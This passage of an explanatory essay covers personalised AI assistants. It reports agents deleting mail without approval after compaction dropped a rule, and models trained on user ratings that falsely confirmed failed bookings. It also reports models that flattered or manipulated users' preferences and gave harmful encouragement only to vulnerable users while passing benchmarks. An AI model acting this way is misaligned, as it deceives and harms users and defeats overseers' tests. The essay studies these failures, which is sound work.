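In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with another model, gpt-oss-120b, and a similar instruction. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. These deletions occurred in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%) and in two of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

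The wider tests placed rules in chats, tool-using sessions and research tasks. On average, the summarising methods retained only 17% of the rules. They lost rules about how to reach an answer most often, and tended to retain preferences between acceptable answers better. Rules were usually more likely to survive if they came near the end of the conversation or if the user had marked them as important.

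More capable models lose fewer rules, but they still lose some. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, had agents rebuild a program under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Across the models, the average rose from 0.92 at the first compaction to 1.93 by the tenth, because each summary drew on an earlier one. Any cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so lost rules don't explain all misconduct.

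The same researchers examined 269 instructions from 44 real programming sessions, and 81% survived the next summary. The figure was 17% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, who mostly used smaller open models and joined separate conversations together to fill the context. In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6% of requests for features, 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Mara's rule about booking resembles the last two kinds. If each summary had a 64% chance of keeping it, independently of the others, the rule would survive three summaries about 26% of the time. A rule that survives once may be more prominent in the next summary, so the true figure could be higher.

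### Repeating the profile

The simplest remedy is to put the user's profile or rules back into the prompt at intervals. Reminders reduced drift in *Drift No More?*. In the inbox experiment, repeating the rule after compaction cut the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions from 30 to 13, which is useful but still far too little protection for someone's mail.

*RECAP* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the original task prompt word for word after every summary. This would preserve the rule in Mara's opening message, but not one she added in her twentieth. Asking for a better summary isn't a dependable alternative. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows that Codex, a programming agent, is already instructed to include constraints and user preferences in its summaries. Salle and colleagues made a similar request in their prompt.

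Designers should probably repeat only the values that matter to the current message, since in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's experiments, naming selected values worked better than including the full profile.

### Checking each reply

A check can catch drift that reminders don't prevent. The adaptive prompt in the study by Liscio and colleagues directly tests this idea, with mixed results. It kept Llama 3.1 8B favoring the value of power throughout the conversation, which the plain prompt did not. On self-direction and security, it did no better than the plain prompt.

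It also acted too late, correcting the next reply after the user had already received the one that drifted. Mara's assistant would do better to check a draft before sending it, as in the rewriting experiment by Rakshit and colleagues. That adds at least one model call to each checked message, so a designer might reserve it for recommendations and purchases. The check also needs the original rule, because if it uses only the summary that lost the rule, it will approve the booking.

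### Keeping rules outside the conversation

For explicit rules, the strongest evidence favours keeping a separate record. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any lasting rule into a list, which the agent then added to every summary. The list retained 90% to 95% of the rules. The researchers also asked a model to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it. With ordinary summaries, it chose correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With the list added, it chose correctly 93% to 96% of the time.

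OpenClaw took a similar step after the incident by writing Yue's rule into a memory file, whose contents survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Saving the entire conversation to a file is less promising, because an agent that has lost a rule has no cue to search for it. Salle and colleagues found that saving the conversation didn't improve task scores, though they didn't test whether it preserved the rules.

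A rule in a list is still text that the model may not follow, so bookings, payments and deletions also need the separate approval program described in the previous section. That program can't enforce a value like care for the climate, which no fixed list of forbidden actions can capture, so values still need selection, reminders and checks.

All of these remedies can make an agent rigid if the record is out of date. After Mara's father recovers from his operation, repeating the old profile would make the assistant more likely to keep avoiding trains. A list of rules also needs a way to remove those that Mara has withdrawn. The gain from one added sentence in *HorizonBench* suggests a way to keep the record current. When Mara mentions the operation, the assistant could ask whether long train journeys now suit her father, then replace the old entry with her answer.

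## Following a user's values without flattering the user or harming others

An assistant should update its records when its user tells it something new about herself, but it shouldn't misstate facts to please her. Suppose Mara, who cares about the climate, has agreed to fly to her sister's wedding. She writes, "The ticket says carbon neutral, so our flight won't emit anything, right?" The plane will still burn fuel and emit carbon dioxide, even if the airline has paid to reduce emissions elsewhere. Agreeing with her would please her but leave her less able to act on her concern for the climate.

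### Agreeing with a claim, sharing a viewpoint and serving a value

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user where accuracy or the user's own interests call for something else. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. It is hard to observe whether a model is pursuing approval, so researchers usually look at its replies instead. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction, qualification or resistance. Under this definition, agreeing with a true claim or respecting a genuine preference isn't sycophantic, so the assistant has no reason to correct Mara's view that trains are worth paying extra for.

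The assistant would agree with Mara's claim by telling her that her flight emits nothing, and adopt her viewpoint by describing the trip in terms of its emissions, since she thinks about travel that way. Serving her values means helping her do what she cares about, which here requires contradicting her. The assistant could reject her claim while sharing her viewpoint and serving her values by telling her that the flight still produces emissions and the train would produce less, but that she put her father's comfort first for this trip.

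It is harder to say when sharing a viewpoint goes too far. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agreement sycophancy, where replies are overly agreeable or flattering, from perspective sycophancy, where they excessively mirror the user's viewpoint. Mara wants emissions near the top when the agent compares trips. But if she asks how a proposed flight tax would work and the agent gives only the environmental case for it, she won't learn enough to judge it.

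A reply can also flatter someone while disagreeing with what they said. If Mara writes, "I think I'm doing something wrong by flying," and the assistant answers that she has done nothing wrong, it contradicts her but may still be telling her what she wants to hear. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) use the term social sycophancy for this kind of affirmation of a user's actions or self-image. A test that only counts agreement with stated claims would miss it.

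### Whether approval shows alignment

The easiest way to find out whether an assistant follows Mara's values is to see whether she approves of what it does. The argument for relying on her approval has four premises:

1. Mara knows her own values better than anyone else does.
2. When she sees a reply or a booking, she can tell whether it serves those values.
3. Her rating reports that judgment.
4. The agent can raise her ratings only by serving her values better.

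If all four are true, high ratings show that the agent is aligned with her.

Mara plausibly knows her own values best, but she may not know how much a plane emits, so she may be unable to tell whether a booking serves those values. If the assistant confirms her mistake about the ticket, she will approve of the flight partly because she believes it does no harm.

Ratings also reflect how a reply makes people feel. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people imagined being in a conflict where online readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed one of their real conflicts with a chatbot over eight rounds. In each experiment, some participants received replies that affirmed the user's actions, and others received replies that didn't.

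In the live conversations, people with the affirming chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than the other participants did, by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. But they rated the replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Nobody else judged these real conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel justified. But nothing suggests that the people with the affirming chatbot had behaved better than the others, so the affirmation itself probably explains their higher ratings of the chatbot.

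A user's approval is evidence of alignment only if she approves replies that serve her values more often than replies that don't. Suppose 80% of the assistant's replies serve Mara's values and she approves 90% of those. If she approves 95% of the rest because they flatter her, the probability that an approved reply serves her values is about 79%, slightly lower than the 80% for all replies.

### Training a model to win approval

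The last premise is weakest when developers train a model on users' ratings, because the model may find other ways to raise them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users talking to Llama 3 8B, trained the model on those ratings, and repeated the process with the new version.

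In one setting, a simulated user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. These users tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, raise doubts about the trip, or carry on as though it had never tried to book. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

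The model exploited weaknesses in these simulated users. The experiment shows what training on their feedback can do, but not how many real people would give similar feedback.

In April 2025, a milder version of the problem reached the public. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

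OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, then began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and later called the release decision wrong. This account is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. It is therefore stronger evidence that user approval failed as a release test than it is of the ratings' effect.

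In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help if people come to regret following flattering advice. But participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, so measuring satisfaction by whether users return could still reward flattery.

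*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner test with real users. The Meta team trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight training gave to a prediction of whether users would react with a heart. Compared with the version with zero weight, the version with a weight of 0.1 received 9.7% more hearts, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28% more. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Too much weight on hearts could also make the model repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

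According to the paper's introduction, the method maintained helpfulness and safety, but both scores fell in the paper's own tests. The model that predicted hearts also penalised some valid refusals, since people rarely reward a refusal even when it is right. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 0.3 extra hearts per thousand messages.

People don't always prefer flattery, however. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets in which people had chosen between replies. In two of them, people favoured the more agreeable reply by a margin of about 9 to 11 percentage points, but in the third, Community Alignment, the margin was only 1.5 points. Most of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters on Chatbot Arena still favoured the more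 agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The effect of human feedback therefore depends on whom developers ask and what they ask them to judge.

The problem remains when an automatic judge replaces people. The same researchers had a language model write scoring rules for 20 desirable values. Its rules for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model on each set of rules and on an opposing set. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rules that promoted these values and 36.9% with the opposing ones. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

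### How a user profile affects agreement

A profile helps an assistant fit its advice to the user, but it can also make the assistant more sycophantic. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 38 US college students spent two weeks asking a chatbot whatever they would normally ask one, and sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas based on Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to other Reddit users. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

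The models answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic replies without context and the estimated change, in percentage points, with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | +12 | +45 |
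| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41 | No significant change | No significant change |

A profile would thus raise Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to roughly 75%. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may explain part of the increase. The result for Llama 4 Scout is also less reliable, because the model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and the researchers excluded those.

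A model can flatter a user it knows little about, but perspective sycophancy, which means mirroring the user's views, required knowing those views. Students compared explanations of ten political topics that two of the models had written with and without access to the students' conversations. Access alone made no significant difference. The explanations moved closer to a student's views only when the model could infer them accurately, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

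Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of user profiles by inventing the users, so they could control what each profile contained. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular user, and gave them to 14 models. Some messages came after a one-paragraph profile of that user, some after a profile of someone else, and some after a long conversation.

Placing the user's own profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points, while someone else's profile made little difference. The increase appeared in all 14 models but ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. When 32,000 tokens of conversation separated the profile from the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than with no context. Without a profile, conversations that revealed something about a user raised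 inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when they came from a different user.

Both studies find that a profile usually increases sycophancy more than raw conversations do, and that the effect varies greatly between models. They complement each other because one used real people's histories and the other used a much larger set of controlled messages. They disagree about unrelated text. Conversations with no connection to the user increased sycophancy by 5 to 15 points in three of Jain's models, whereas a long series of mathematics, science and coding questions reduced it by 1.5 points in the later study. The kind of text may matter, but neither study tested that directly. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the later result, because 38 users could be too few to detect an increase of a few points.

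The findings suggest answering factual questions without the profile. Mara's assistant could check the claim about her ticket in a separate call that contains no information about her, then use her profile to decide what to recommend. Jain and colleagues also suggest comparing a reply with one generated without context. The comparison would reveal flattery caused by the profile, but not the flattery that models produce without it, which appeared in 30% to 73% of replies in their tests.

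Designers should also be careful with notes about how a user takes criticism. In the later study, models with no profile agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages that showed little openness to disagreement, compared with 14.0% of those that showed a lot. A note that Mara dislikes being contradicted might have a similar effect on every reply.

### An agent that changes what the user wants

An agent can also satisfy a user by making her easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that standard alignment methods score an agent's actions with one fixed set of preferences, although people's preferences change and the agent can influence them. If the agent maximises the user's satisfaction at each moment, its total score is

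U = Σ R(θₜ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here aₜ is the agent's action at time t, and sₜ and sₜ₊₁ are the situations before and after it. The symbol θₜ stands for the user's state of mind at that time, including her preferences and beliefs, and R is the score she gives the action in that state.

Suppose Mara gives each train booking 1 point. The assistant could book a flight instead and send her a message that plays down its emissions. She dislikes this and gives the first flight −4, but the message makes her care less about the climate, so she gives each later flight 3. Over three trips, trains earn a total of 3 points and persuasion earns 2, but over four trips, trains earn 4 and persuasion earns 5. An assistant that plans four trips ahead would therefore score higher by changing her mind, even though she would have objected to this when she hired it.

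Planning less far ahead removes this incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later, so an agent that ignores the future has more reason to use it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for deciding whose preferences should count, all of which have serious weaknesses.

| Standard | Which of Mara's preferences count | Main weakness |
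|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she has at each moment | It can reward making her easier to please |
| Final reward | Those she ends up with | Any persuasion counts as good if it works |
| Initial reward | Those she starts with | It can hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the agent | It gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
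| Constrained real-time reward | Her current ones, if they change only as they would have without the agent | It may leave the agent almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | Her current ones, one step at a time | It ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the agent could lead her to have | It may allow only inaction |

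An agent held to the user's initial preferences can still change them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An agent helps him become one, and he then finds that he hates being a poet.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, unambiguous desirability, allows the agent to influence the user only if she would rate the result at least as highly as inaction by the agent under every set of preferences she could come to have. This rules out playing down the emissions, because the present Mara would object. But it might also rule out booking trains, because a Mara whom the assistant had persuaded to love flying might prefer no assistant to one that books trains. Her preferences count even though the assistant never brings them about.

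The formulas also can't distinguish honest influence from manipulation. Telling Mara the truth about her "carbon neutral" ticket may annoy her at first and change what she wants from later trips, so the scores could be the same as in the example of persuasion. Carroll and colleagues accept that the right standard may depend on facts their model leaves out. Some of those facts are about how the change happened, such as whether the information was true and whether Mara knew the assistant was trying to persuade her.

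When Mara's priorities change, the assistant could store the new ranking in its memory, along with what it had told her before the change. If she moves the climate to third place after the assistant has recommended 20 flights in a row, it should show her those recommendations and ask whether she really wants the new ranking.

### Where the user's values stop deciding

The assistant should use Mara's values to decide how to trade her money against her time or comfort, but not to decide what is true. Her values also don't entitle her to harm other people. Suppose a hotel has one wheelchair-accessible room left, and she tells the assistant to say that her father uses a wheelchair when he doesn't. The request fits her first value, her family's comfort, but the lie could deprive another guest of a room they need.

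An agent that tends to affirm its user may not consider the other person in a conflict at all. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models statements describing problematic actions, including deception and harm to relationships, 47% of the replies that took a clear position endorsed the action. In their experiments, affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person.

The law sets further limits, for example if Mara wants to take wedding flowers across a border where plant imports are illegal. The company that provides the assistant may add its own rules, such as a ban on buying medicine even where that is legal.

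Guan and colleagues arrange such limits in layers. The universal layer of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness takes precedence, and the agent optimises for personal preferences within those limits. The agent therefore shouldn't lie to the hotel, however much more comfortable that would make Mara's father. Honesty and harmlessness work reasonably well as limits, but helpfulness fits less well because what helps Mara depends largely on what she wants.

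OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, has a similar role. OpenAI says it starts from the document's principles and gives users as much control over the model's behaviour as is safe and feasible. But its layers are less separate than those in the survey. Guan and colleagues would learn personal trade-offs from feedback and set universal ones from ethical principles, whereas OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models how to apply the principles. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April update came out. A written limit therefore does little unless training rewards following it and someone tests for compliance before release.

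One objection to layered designs is that they let the provider's values prevail. Guan and colleagues warn that central control over alignment can impose the creators' values on everyone. Even a limit that sounds neutral, such as one on sycophancy, requires judgment. Cheng and colleagues note that the human answers they used for comparison probably reflect American norms, so a reply they measure as sycophantic might be ordinary politeness elsewhere.

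The objection is much weaker against limits that require accuracy or protect other people than against rules about how Mara should live. She loses little if the provider insists on accurate emissions figures, but she would lose a great deal if it decided that her father's comfort should count for less. When a provider's rule blocks something she wants, the assistant should at least tell her, because otherwise she may think it is acting on her values.

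### Consent, privacy and persuasion

A profile can contain things that the user never chose to share. In the study by Jain and colleagues, two models described students' political views based on two weeks of ordinary questions. Students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's description as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. A profile can also use data from outside conversations with the assistant. Google's Gemini, for example, can use a person's web search history. Mara's consent also doesn't cover the other people in her profile, such as her father, who may not want a company to store details of his hip.

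Jain and colleagues suggest showing the profile at the top of the conversation, marking which details influenced each reply and letting users turn personalisation down. This would give Mara more control than a single consent form, because she could object when the assistant used a detail in a way she hadn't expected.

Details about a user that improve advice can also make manipulation more effective. Mara's profile shows that she will pay more for her father's comfort. A good assistant uses this to find him a seat with more legroom, but an assistant that earned commission could use it to tell her that he would sleep best at whichever expensive hotel it was recommending. One test is whether the recommendation would still persuade her if she saw the other options and the commission.

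Experiments by Williams and colleagues suggest that storing only what Mara values, and nothing about how easily she is persuaded, wouldn't be enough to protect her. In their simulated conversations resembling therapy, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The trained model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them that encouragement, while it continued to treat the others properly. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say that the users were gullible. The researchers expect the problem to be worse for models trained separately for each user, which is a reason for caution about training a separate adapter on Mara's ratings.

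Ordinary tests may not reveal this behaviour. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, because those benchmarks didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. An auditor checking how Mara's assistant treats her would have to test it with her profile, and would need her permission to see that profile.
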